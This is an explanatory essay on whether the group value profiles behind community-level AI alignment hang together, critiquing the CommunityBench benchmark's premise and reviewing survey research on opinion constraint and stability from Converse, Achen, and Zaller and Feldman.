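# How coherent are the group value profiles that community-level AI alignment relies on?

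## What does community-level alignment assume about a group's values?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Nothing in this training makes the continuations helpful, safe or acceptable to anyone in particular. Alignment is the further work of making a model behave in line with what people intend and value. Developers usually do this with more training, on sample answers and human ratings, and sometimes only by placing instructions ahead of the user's question. They have to decide whose values the model should match. The choice hardly matters for arithmetic, but it matters a good deal for a question about what grown children owe their parents.

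Most deployed systems apply a single standard of helpfulness and safety to everyone, which disadvantages people whose norms differ from that standard. Personalization fits the model to one user at a time, but a single user provides little data and the fitting is expensive. Community-level alignment falls between the two, training or steering a model to match the preferences of a group, such as a nation, a demographic category or an online forum. *Handle with CARE* (2026), a study of how well models reproduce the reactions of online communities, describes this approach as an emerging subfield.

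Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give another argument for the middle position in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They point out that appropriate behaviour in a social situation depends on relationships and shared expectations, which no list of one person's preferences contains. On their view, a model would need information about the community even if personalization were free.

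Developers must separately decide what the model should do with the community's views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes covering the range of views that people hold, answering faithfully from one stated perspective, and giving each answer as often as the population gives it. Reproducing how often each answer occurs can work for a divided group, at least one question at a time, but a model that answers *as* the group needs its members to largely agree. Either way, the developer needs a group value profile, which is a set of answers or preferences across many questions that represents the group.

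### CommunityBench and its premise

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) argue for community-level alignment and build a large benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to measure it. They start from the claim that people belong to social clusters whose members show "high intra-group value consistency", which they present as a fact about society without citing any measurement of it.

Lin and Wei want to pool the noisy behaviour of individuals into a robust signal for the group. This depends heavily on members sharing values. When they do, the differences between their votes are mostly noise, and averaging leaves the shared value. But averaging also removes real disagreement, and the result may then be a view that nobody holds.

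The benchmark is based on Common Identity and Common Bond theory, a theory from social psychology that groups cohere either because members identify with the group or because they have ties to one another. The theory explains attachment, but people can be attached to a group, and even more easily to each other, without agreeing about much.

The data come from Reddit, a discussion site made up of many thousands of forums, called subreddits, where users write posts, comment on them and vote posts and comments up or down. CommunityBench has 12,149 test questions from 6,919 communities, with material from December 2020 to September 2025. Lin and Wei used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the profiles. For each subreddit, it summarized the fifty most upvoted posts as statements of shared values and a collective worldview. For each discussion thread, it described the style, the structure and the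 spread of stances in the top twenty comments.

A profile made this way will read as coherent whether or not the members agree. The instructions for the compact version require exactly three bullet points of at most fifteen words each, on who the group believes it is, what it values, and how warm and competent it appears. Fifty popular posts from a bitterly divided forum would also produce three coherent-sounding bullet points.

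Each test question pairs a post with about four of its comments as answer options, and the votes on those comments stand for the community's preference. There are four tasks.

In preference identification, the model uses the profile and the post to predict which of four options the community liked best. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the seventeen models Lin and Wei tested, was right 40.3% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 38.6% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

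In preference distribution prediction, a model predicts the share of support for each option. Lin and Wei compare the predicted order of the options with the true order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Grok-4 had the best score, 0.17. Lin and Wei also measure the distance between predicted and true shares. DeepSeek-R1 came closest on this measure, although its tau was only 0.009. A model can therefore predict shares close to the true ones even when its ranking of the options is almost unrelated to members' preferences, for example by guessing a nearly even split.

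In community identification, the model sees the post, the options and the distribution of votes, and has to pick the community from a list of candidates. GPT-4o was 84.3% accurate, but this is weak evidence that communities have recognizable values. When Lin and Wei removed the vote distribution to check for leakage, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. Topic and wording are enough to identify most communities, much as a question about bicycle gears identifies a cycling forum.

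In the last task, community-consistent generation, the model must write a reply that fits the community. Three language models judge the replies in pairs, and the wins and losses are converted into a chess-style rating. One of the judges, GPT-4o, is also among the models being tested. DeepSeek-R1 led with 812, ahead of Grok-4 with 479. The judges are instructed to choose the reply that better matches the profile's tone, style and habits of communication, so the task mostly tests voice.

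None of the four tasks measures whether members agree, so the results don't support the premise. The low scores on the first two tasks don't refute it either, because they may have other causes. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, may have had too little information about the communities, which would fit their lower accuracy on smaller ones. The profiles may also have too little detail, or the votes may be too noisy.

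### What the votes show about agreement

One number in CommunityBench comes closer. Lin and Wei report a mean preference entropy of 1.54. Entropy measures how evenly support is spread over the options. If option *i* has the share *p*ᵢ of the support, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the support, and with four options it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each has a quarter. Lin and Wei don't name a unit, but it must be bits, which come from base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the maximum for four options would be only 1.39, so a mean of 1.54 would be impossible for questions with four options on average. In bits, 1.54 is 77% of the maximum.

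That is a long way from consensus, but entropy alone doesn't show how a community is divided. A community that splits 62, 18, 10 and 10% has an entropy of 1.54 bits, with a solid majority for one answer. A community that splits 42, 35, 23 and 0% has the same entropy, but its members are divided among three answers, none with a majority.

The shares are also estimates, and they don't measure quite the right thing. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, upvotes minus downvotes, so a score of 5 may come from 15 votes or from 195. Lin and Wei infer the hidden counts using the whole post's upvote ratio, then smooth them by adding the same number of imaginary upvotes to every option under a post before calculating the shares. This smoothing makes the distribution more even, which raises its entropy. Their choice of options tends to lower it, since they deliberately mix popular and unpopular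 comments and discard any set with identical scores. They also pick comments that contrast in meaning and sentiment, which makes the questions livelier than a forum's usual discussions.

The entropy of 1.54 bits may not reflect disagreement, because a Reddit user can upvote as many comments as they like. If every member upvoted all four options, the shares would be even and the entropy would be 2 bits, with no disagreement at all. The 1.54 bits therefore cannot disprove the premise, but the benchmark's data, taken at face value, look nothing like strong agreement.

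A vote is also weak evidence of a person's values. Wu and Bodhwani warn that engagement is not necessarily endorsement. Yao and colleagues studied people's written reasons for preferring one chatbot reply to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the reasons mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. These people were paid raters, not Reddit users, but there is little reason to think that upvotes reflect values more closely. The people who vote are also only part of the community. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), which proposes to align models with communities by learning from the content those communities accept, concedes that acceptance reflects active participants, moderators and the design of the platform.

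Asking members directly avoids most of this. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*, surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits, drawing on the same theory of identity and bonds as CommunityBench. Respondents ranked nine values, including quality of content, trust, safety and democracy, by importance in a community they belonged to. On average, a respondent placed safety 1.97 ranks away from the community's mean, and the other values 1.74 ranks away. If people ranked the nine values at random, the figure would be about 2.2. Members therefore agree somewhat more than they would by chance, and part of that agreement is common to Reddit as a whole, where quality of content tends to come first. Ordinary members' wish for more democracy was also over twice as strong as moderators'. The respondents were volunteers ranking values about how to run a forum,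 so agreement on politics or morals could be higher or lower. Still, the survey directly measures the agreement that CommunityBench assumes, and that agreement was not high.

### Groups as surveys describe them

Most group targets come from surveys rather than votes. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used Pew Research Center polls to build OpinionQA, which gives the answers of 60 US demographic groups to 1,498 questions. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does the same for countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions. The paper acknowledges that averaging within a country hides a good deal of variation and calls the averaging a simplifying assumption. Some of the GlobalOpinionQA questions come from the World Values Survey, a long-running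 study of beliefs and values across nations, whose eighth round began in 2024. Its seventh round and its European sister survey together reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Newer collections ask people to choose between chatbot replies. The largest is the Community Alignment dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), with 233,319 comparisons from five countries.

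In survey research, an *item* is one question with its fixed answer options. The *marginal distribution* of an item is the share of the group that gives each answer, regardless of their answers to other items. The *joint distribution* of several items is the share that gives each combination of answers. *Correlation* measures how closely the answers to two items are related. For two yes-or-no items, it is 1 if people always give the same answer to both, 0 if the answers are unrelated, and negative if people who say yes to one tend to say no to the other.

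Suppose we ask three groups of 100 people whether family should come first in life and whether people should respect authority more. The numbers are invented.

| Members who agree with | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| both statements | 55 | 36 | 20 |
| only the family statement | 5 | 24 | 40 |
| only the authority statement | 5 | 24 | 40 |
| neither statement | 35 | 16 | 0 |
| Share agreeing with each statement | 60% | 60% | 60% |
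| Correlation between the two answers | 0.79 | 0.00 | −0.67 |

All three groups have the same marginal distributions, so a developer who works from those would write the same profile for each, with family first and respect for authority. That profile fits 55 members of group A and 20 of group C. Profiles with more items fit even fewer people. With ten unrelated items and a 60% majority on each, fewer than one member in a hundred holds all ten majority opinions.

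OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both define their targets by marginal distributions, which describe the answers to each question separately. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from individual people's answers, so their data showed which answers went together, but the target leaves this out. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) calls matching the marginals "a low bar for success". In its example, a model matches the level of support for each of two policies but misses that the people who support one oppose the other.

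If 60% of a group agree with a statement in both 2020 and 2026, everyone may have kept the same view, or equal numbers may have switched in each direction. Distinguishing these cases requires a *panel*, a survey that interviews the same people at two or more times, called waves. The World Values Survey normally draws new respondents each round, but Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes how the Dutch arm added a panel element for 2012, 2020 and 2026. Even in a panel, some answers change only because people misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer on a whim. The *reliability* of an item is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects lasting differences between people rather than this kind of noise. Researchers often estimate it by asking the same people twice.

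### Four claims in one assumption

With these terms the phrase "value consistency" comes apart into four claims, each of which evidence can support or undermine.

1. Members' opinions hang together. One opinion of a person helps to predict that person's others, which political scientists call constraint. Without it a profile says nothing about questions that nobody asked.
2. Members' opinions last. Otherwise a model trained on one year's answers matches a group that has since moved on, or that never had settled opinions on the matter.
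3. Members share their opinions with each other, and differ in them from other groups. Otherwise the group is the wrong unit.
4. The group's answers add up to a meaningful whole, an outlook that somebody could hold and act on. Otherwise the profile is just a list of majorities.

A profile can pass one of these tests and fail another. In group A of the table, opinions are strongly correlated, so the group splits into two camps, of 55 and 35 people, that agree on little. In a group where 95% agree with each statement, and those who dissent on one are no more likely than anyone else to dissent on the other, agreement is almost complete but the correlation is zero. If thirty people switch sides in each direction, the group's figure stays the same even though more than half of its members have changed their answer.

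Real data are mixed in the same way. Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between replies that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. Scores in each country clustered around the middle, which gives the country a usable average, but substantial numbers of people fell in every corner of the range. Yao and colleagues, with more than 150 participants each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, found that demographic groups within a culture differed nearly as much as the cultures did. The average difference in questionnaire values was 0.306 between groups and 0.354 between cultures. The demographic groups were smaller samples, which differ more by chance, but a single demographic group also matched its culture worse than a random subset of participants did.

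The same participants also ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. A person's questionnaire profile correctly predicted the order of a pair of those values about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yao and colleagues used a language model to translate the situational values into the questionnaire's categories, and translation errors may explain some of the weak result. But the order of values also changed with the topic. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions of law and social justice, and far below it in questions about how to lead one's own life. A model that applied a single order from a group's profile to every topic would therefore rank these two values wrongly in one of them.

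## What is constraint between opinions, and how much did the first surveys find?

Without constraint between its members' opinions, a group's profile cannot guide a model on questions they weren't asked. The modern debate about constraint starts with Converse's 1964 essay. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* used national surveys from 1956 to 1960 to compare American politicians, candidates and activists with ordinary citizens. Converse concluded that most citizens' political opinions had little to do with each other, and that many of their answers expressed no opinion at all. The publisher of *The Nature of Belief Systems Reconsidered*, which reprints the essay with later assessments, calls the essay the foundational document of modern public-opinion research.

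### Static and dynamic constraint

Converse defines a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes that some form of constraint binds together. *Static constraint* is our success in predicting a person's other opinions from one we already know. His example is an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme. Most observers would guess that this person is a conservative who also opposes nationalizing industries, federal aid to schools and steeply progressive taxes. The more often such guesses are right across a population, the stronger the constraint.

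*Dynamic constraint* is the probability that a change in one opinion would require, in the person's own mind, a compensating change in another. Suppose a voter likes a policy and a party, and is pleased that the party supports the policy. Then the party switches sides. Once the voter can no longer deny the switch, they have to think less of either the party or the policy. Converse calls the opinion that stays the same more central to the belief system.

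A survey that interviews people once can measure only static constraint, and high static constraint does not guarantee dynamic constraint. In experiments by Coppock and Green (2022), even an elite sample showed no dynamic constraint.

### How opinions come to go together

In Converse's view, logic does less than psychology to bind opinions together, and psychology does less than society.

It is inconsistent to want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once, but people notice the conflict only if they think about the three together. In the 1950s, Americans who wanted more welfare services were, if anything, keener than others on cutting taxes. Converse also cites an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without pointing out the connection. When the students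 answered again a week later, their answers were more consistent, apparently just from seeing the related statements in one sitting. Politicians think about politics far more often than most voters do, so they have more chances to notice such conflicts.

The psychological source of constraint is a broad conviction, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, from which many narrower opinions seem to follow, though they may not. For example, the Shakers and the Amish are both religious sects that withdrew from the secular world. The Shakers prized machinery and built a prototype of the washing machine, although someone who knew only the Amish would expect them to distrust machines.

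Constraint has two social sources. People in the same social position share interests and information, which leads them to some of the same combinations of views. More importantly, very few people put together a wide-ranging belief system of their own. Everyone else receives ideas in "packages", from sources that present them as if they naturally belong together. People have to learn "what goes with what", and find it harder to learn why. Converse expected that a large majority of Americans knew that Communists were atheists, but that no more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. Packages can also change. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans, but about eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left.

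If constraint depends on learning the packages, people who know less about politics should show less of it. One man in the surveys called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich. He also felt strongly that private business should run electric power and housing. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to want.

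Few people had learned much about which opinions go together. When interviewers in 1956 asked people to discuss the parties and candidates in their own words, only 2.5% relied on a broad dimension such as liberal versus conservative. Another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much or clearly understanding it. The largest share, 42%, judged the parties according to which social groups they would help or hurt. Another 24% judged by whether times had been good or bad, or by a single policy, and 22.5% mentioned no policy matter at all. When the interviewers returned in 1960 and asked what "liberal" and "conservative" meant, 37% could not say.

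### Candidates and voters in 1958

Someone who can't explain the word "conservative" may still hold consistently conservative opinions. To test this, Converse compared the opinions of candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with those of a national sample of the electorate. He used four domestic issues (jobs, aid to schools, public housing, and fair treatment of Black Americans), three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments, and isolationism), and party preference.

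His measure of constraint between two items is a coefficient called gamma, which compares people in pairs. Take any two people who differ on both items. The pair is concordant if the person further to the left on one item is also further to the left on the other, and discordant if not. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Gamma is 1 if every pair is concordant, 0 if concordant and discordant pairs are equally common, and −1 if every pair is discordant. At a gamma of 0.53, 76.5% of the pairs are concordant. At a gamma of 0.23, 61.5% are, which is not far above the 50% that unrelated opinions would give.

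| Average coefficient | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The averages ignore plus and minus signs, and Converse concedes that averaging gammas is a crude way to summarize them. Still, the contrast is large, since the public's opinions *within* domestic or foreign policy were linked slightly more weakly than the candidates' opinions *across* the two. Gamma also makes both groups' opinions look more closely linked, because it leaves out every pair of people who gave the same answer to either item. Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, warns that it tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. For the invented group A in the earlier table, where the correlation was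 0.79, gamma would be 0.97.

Some of the public's opinions were related in the opposite direction from those of politicians. Candidates who favoured federal aid to schools also tended to favour an active role abroad, with a coefficient of 0.35, but among the public the coefficient was −0.17. Using the combinations familiar from politicians to fill gaps in the public's profile would therefore have been less accurate here than assuming no connection.

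Converse suspected that historians make this mistake when they infer a movement's beliefs from its leaders. The American Anti-Slavery Society had enrolled 3 to 4% of adults outside the South by 1840. The Republican Party, founded on abolition, won 46% of the presidential vote there within two years of forming. Converse doubted that most of these voters cared much about slavery, though he admitted his evidence was circumstantial.

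The public's constraint was weak, with one exception. Two items, on fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing and on federal action to desegregate schools, had a coefficient of 0.57, while the highest of the public's other 28 coefficients was 0.45. For the candidates, a roughly similar pair reached only 0.31. Converse argued that most citizens answered both items from their feelings about a visible group, while politicians also had views on federal power and on aid to schools. One pair of items is limited evidence, but it suggests that the public's opinions can be tightly linked when a question makes clear which group stands to gain or lose.

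The two samples answered different questions, which weakens the comparison. On jobs, voters responded to the statement that the federal government should ensure that everyone who wants work can find it. Candidates had to choose between federal programmes, such as large public works, and leaving the problem to private industry or to state and local government. Achen (1975) argues in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that this difference reduces the force of the finding, because small changes in wording can shift answers considerably.

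The wording may also have affected the public's coefficients, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Housing was the only one of the four domestic items on which agreeing was the conservative answer. A tendency to agree would therefore lower the three coefficients that involve housing, which average 0.09, and raise the other three, which average 0.36. It can't fully explain the gap, though, because the isolationism and economic aid items were also worded in opposite directions and still had a coefficient of 0.33.

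These items are all about policy, whereas a value profile usually contains more general commitments. Converse expected the same contrast between clergy and churchgoers on religious questions, but had no data on it. He does cite two studies of general principles. Herbert McClosky found a similar gap between party delegates and the public on statements about democracy and freedom. James Prothro and C. W. Grigg found wide support for freedom and tolerance in general, but less when people were asked about specific cases. Converse thought that people sincerely held both opinions without seeing that the principle applied to the case. If so, a profile that lists only the principle would be a poor guide to people's opinions on specific cases.

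### The same people over four years

The surveys of 1956, 1958 and 1960 followed the same people, so Converse could also check whether they kept their opinions. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Yet Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate that followed, that the totals on each side hardly moved. A profile of the electorate based on those totals would have looked stable throughout.

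Party identification was far more stable than opinions on any issue. Converse found this ironic, since in theory a party is only a means to the policies people want. Among the issues, opinions were most stable on the two about Black Americans, closely followed by guaranteed jobs. They were least stable on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, which Converse considered the most ideological question.

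He had no panel data on politicians, so he used roll-call votes in Congress to estimate that about eighteen congressmen in twenty would take the same position two years later. This estimate may be too high, because congressmen vote in public and have to answer for changing sides, while survey respondents can change sides without anyone noticing.

Converse needed the panel to answer an objection to his findings on constraint. A correlation across people can't show how opinions connect in one person's mind. If half the public thought a country generous at home must also be generous abroad, and the other half thought it must save its money for home, each person's opinions would fit together, but the correlation across the whole public would be zero. Ordinary people may therefore just combine ideas in their own ways.

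Converse reasoned that if these private systems meant something to the people who held them, their answers should at least stay the same from one interview to the next. The answers changed, so he rejected the idea. Instability also limits constraint, because an answer that changes haphazardly cannot predict anything else well. But Converse's argument works only if the opinions themselves were unstable. If vague questions caused most of the changes, as Achen maintains, people could have had stable private belief systems that the survey failed to detect.

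### The black and white model

Another puzzle in the panel was that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions drift, the more recent answers should predict better.

To see why, suppose 200 people split evenly on an issue, and each has a 65% chance of staying on the same side from one interview to the next. After two years, 130 of them are on their original side, the same thirteen in twenty that Converse observed. After four years, the people on their original side are those who stayed twice and those who switched twice, which is 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5% of the group (109 people). The correlation with the first answer drops from 0.30 after two years to 0.09 after four.

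Now suppose instead that 60 of the 200 people have a fixed opinion, while the other 140 have none and toss a coin at every interview. Between 1956 and 1958, all 60 of those with fixed opinions stay on the same side, and so do 70 of the others by chance, which again makes 130. Between 1956 and 1960 the count is also 130, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones. The correlation is 0.30 over either interval.

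Converse called this the "black and white" model because it divides the public into people with perfectly stable opinions and people who answer at random. He knew of only one other simple mixture that would produce the pattern, in which some people deliberately switched sides every time, and he dismissed it as absurd.

Converse could also test the model. If it is right, everyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was a coin-tosser, so their answers in 1958 and 1960 should be unrelated. In the example, those who kept their side are the 60 people with opinions and 70 coin-tossers who gave the same answer twice by chance, so their answers in 1958 and 1960 should correlate at 60/130, or 0.46. For the question on private business, Converse calculated from the real answers that the correlation should be 0.00 for the changers and 0.47 for the rest. He found 0.004 and 0.49.

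The fit is impressive, but it covers only one question, which Converse had picked because it seemed the likeliest to fit. The other issues fit less well, with pairs such as 0.07 and 0.35. Converse attributed this to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds. He admitted he couldn't test this explanation rigorously, because once the model includes such people, many other models fit as well.

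Researchers now call an answer from someone with no real opinion a *non-attitude*. Such answers certainly exist. Smith describes a survey in the Cincinnati area in which a third of respondents took sides on a law that the researchers had made up. But people often guess what an unfamiliar law is about from its name and answer from their general outlook. They might well guess the same way next time, in which case their answers aren't random like coin flips.

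A later test also casts doubt on the idea that people with unstable opinions answer at random. In *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, Hill (2001) added to the model a group of people who change their minds for good reason, then applied it to Swiss citizens who gave their views on reducing pollution four times in nearly two years. The unstable respondents looked more like ambivalent people, with reasons on both sides, than like people with no thoughts on the issue.

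### Issue publics

Converse concluded that each issue has its own *issue public*, the part of the population with a real opinion on it. He excluded people whose answers changed sides or who said at some point that they had no opinion. None of the eight issue publics included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest, on private business, included less than 20%. The number of people who belonged to all eight was more than five times what chance would predict, as was the number who belonged to none. Mostly, though, different issues engaged different people.

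Among people who belonged to the issue publics for both items in a pair, constraint came much closer to the level of the candidates. The method itself partly produces this result, because removing unstable answers reduces noise and so raises correlations. Better evidence comes from people who had brought up a subject, such as race, unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that subject were much more stable than other people's, and almost as stable as party identification.

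Non-attitudes can distort a group value profile because they count as much as opinions do. Suppose the 60 people with opinions in the example split 45 to 15 in favour of a proposal, while the 140 others split evenly. The survey will show 57.5% support, although 75% of those with an opinion are in favour. The others may also split unevenly. In Erikson's version of the black and white model for the question on private business, people without an opinion gave one of the two answers 58.6% of the time. If the 60 people with opinions rejected that answer by 40 to 20, it would still get 102 of the 200 responses, and the profile would show a majority for a view that two thirds of the people with an opinion oppose.

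## Does instability lie in people's opinions or in the survey questions?

Converse attributed the changing answers to people who had no real opinion. But people with firm opinions can also change their answers if the question is vague. Suppose a voter wants the government to create jobs only during a recession. An interviewer asks whether they agree that the government should ensure that everyone who wants work can find it. The voter may think of the last recession and agree, then think of ordinary years at the next interview and disagree, without having changed their opinion. Achen argued in 1975 that such vagueness explains nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data.

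If Achen is right that a group's members have lasting opinions, a developer who wants a value profile needs better questions or more of them. Better questions won't help much if the opinions themselves waver, because there would be few stable opinions to measure.

### How error weakens a correlation

Achen's argument relies on a simple model of a survey answer. A person's answer *x* is their true opinion *t* plus an error *e*:

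$$x = t + e$$

The error includes anything that pushes the answer away from the opinion on the day, such as an ambiguous word, answer options that don't fit, or a slip. The model assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to people's opinions and to each other. The variance of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread, is then the variance of the opinions plus the variance of the errors. The reliability *R* is the opinions' share of the total:

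$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The correlation between the answers to two questions is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, divided by the square root of the product of their variances. Errors that are unrelated to everything else add nothing to the covariance, but they do increase the variances. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

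$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Unreliable survey questions make the correlation between people's answers weaker than the correlation between their opinions, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If people's opinions on two issues correlate at 0.8, and each question has a reliability of 0.5, the answers will correlate at only 0.4. A researcher who treated 0.4 as the correlation between the opinions would think they were loosely connected.

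Asking more questions reduces the problem. Suppose the survey has ten questions on each issue, all about the same underlying opinion. In a person's average answer the opinion remains, while the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to a tenth. The reliability of an average of *k* such questions is

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

With ten questions this comes to 0.91, and the observed correlation between the two issues rises from 0.4 to about 0.73.

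The same reasoning applies to one question that people answer in two interviews. A low correlation between the interviews may come from changed opinions or from error, and two interviews can't show which. Three can, provided that the reliability stays the same and that changes of opinion in the second interval don't depend on what happened in the first. If *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ are the true correlations over the two intervals, the observed ones are

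$$r_{12} = R\,s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = R\,s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = R\,s_{12}\,s_{23}$$

so that *R* = *r*₁₂*r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃. If neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.40, and the first and third at 0.32, the reliability is 0.5 and the true correlation over each interval is 0.8. The closer *r*₁₃ comes to the other two, the more of the instability the method attributes to error. In Converse's panel the four-year correlations were about as high as the two-year ones. Converse had explained this pattern with coin-tossers, but stable opinions and unreliable questions would produce it as well.

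### The case against the questions

Achen applied a model of this type to the three interviews that Converse had used. Smith reports that the same people's answers two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5. After Achen corrected for error, these correlations were large. If opinions had not changed at all, the raw correlations would roughly equal the reliability, which is the share of variation in answers that is not error. Half or more of the variation in a typical answer would then be error.

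Error on this scale would also make the constraint between opinions look much weaker than it is. In Converse's comparison, the average coefficient between domestic opinions was 0.23 for the public and 0.53 for the candidates. Correcting for a reliability of one half would raise the public's figure to about 0.46, although the attenuation formula holds only roughly for these coefficients, which are gammas. The candidates' figure would rise too if their answers contained error, so some of the gap would probably remain.

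The model's assumption that errors don't depend on opinions is certainly false, because a person who strongly agrees can only err towards the middle. Achen checked how much this mattered by merging the answer options into three. This should have made the problem worse, but the results hardly changed.

It matters more whether the errors come from the questions or from the people answering them. If Converse was right, people who know and care little about politics should have much larger errors than others. Achen estimated the size of each respondent's errors and found only slight differences between kinds of people. The estimates were rough, which would hide some real differences, but Achen judged the relationships between respondents' characteristics and their errors too weak for that to change the conclusion. In 1979, Erikson, who called this comparison "the key issue of the controversy",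 also found little difference.

Converse didn't accept that the wording was to blame. According to Smith, he argued that the questions were easy to understand, and that a team that had written reliable questions on other subjects was unlikely to write bad ones about policy. He also argued that politicians gave well-connected answers to the same simple questions. The American politicians' questions had in fact differed from the public's, but later research found that politicians' answers were much more stable even when the questions were identical. Defenders of Achen could reply that politicians find the questions less vague because they are used to the vocabulary of policy. But that would mean vagueness depends partly on who is answering, so the questions alone would not explain the instability.

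Some answers clearly come from people with little or no opinion. In an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large US survey, 4.7% of people said "don't know" when asked how liberal or conservative they were, but 22.4% did when the question offered that option. Smith also cites a Gallup poll in which 96% had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, although a quarter didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time and another 8% wrongly believed it was. People can, however, care about balanced budgets without knowing the budget's current state. Smith concludes that people range from having no opinion at all to having a firm one, a continuum obscured by both Converse's division of people into two groups and Achen's idea that everyone has a true opinion.

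Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder made the strongest case for measurement error in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They combined many questions on a broad area, such as economic policy, into a *scale*, a single score for each person. This averaging reduced the error, so they didn't need to estimate it. The more questions a scale included, the more stable people's scores became, until they approached the stability of party identification, which typically correlates at 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews. Well-informed people's scores were more stable than poorly informed people's, but the correlations differed by only 0.15 on average.

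Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, recalculated the results for their 25-question economic scale. They took people interviewed in both 1992 and 1996 for the American National Election Studies, the long-running series that grew out of the surveys Converse used, and divided them into fifths by general political knowledge. On average across the fifths, people's 1992 and 1996 answers to a single question correlated at about 0.35, and their scores on the full scale at about 0.71.

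Freeze and Montgomery (2015) came to a similar conclusion in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, using panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. They used a statistical method meant to separate people's opinions on an issue from the effects of how a question measures them. They found surprisingly stable preferences in many policy areas in all three periods, among people at every level of political sophistication.

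### People with reasons on both sides

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) reject Converse and Achen's shared assumption that a person with a real opinion on an issue has just one. They argue that most people hold a mix of *considerations*, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and that on most issues some of these conflict. People answer a survey question using whichever considerations come to mind at that moment.

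Their example is one of 28 people whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed at length about equality, a man she called Vincent Sartori. Sartori couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. He had thought about the issue, so he hardly had a non-attitude, but he had no settled view that better wording could have uncovered. He might well favour the guarantee after reading about a millionaire and oppose it after hearing about a neighbour who wouldn't take a job.

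The theory predicts that many people will change their answers even over a short time, and many do. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer both times, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance. But just 13% switched from one side to the other. Most of the others who changed their answers moved into or out of the middle position or "unsure", as people with reasons on both sides might.

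It also explains why earlier questions affect later answers. In an experiment during the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked about letting American reporters into Russia, which most favoured. The earlier question had presumably made them think about fairness. Because this effect pushed answers in one direction, surveying more people would not cancel it out. A profile of the group would show either wide opposition to the reporters or strong support for them, depending on which version of the questionnaire was used.

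Zaller and Feldman also criticize the term "measurement error". Estimates typically attribute at least half of the variation in an answer to it, but nobody had shown what it consisted of. They saw it as essentially another name for variation that researchers couldn't explain.

If they are right, averaging many questions removes real variation in a person's opinions as well as mistakes. Imagine someone whose considerations on economic policy favour the left 60% of the time and the right 40% of the time. Each question brings one of these considerations to mind at random, and the person understands the question and answers accordingly. The chance that they take the same side on a single question in two interviews is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, barely above chance. On a 25-question scale, where the side with more answers wins, they come out on the left about 85% of the time, so they are on the same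 side in both interviews about 74% of the time. The scale is much more stable because it measures the balance of the person's considerations, but their opinion on any one policy is as unsettled as before.

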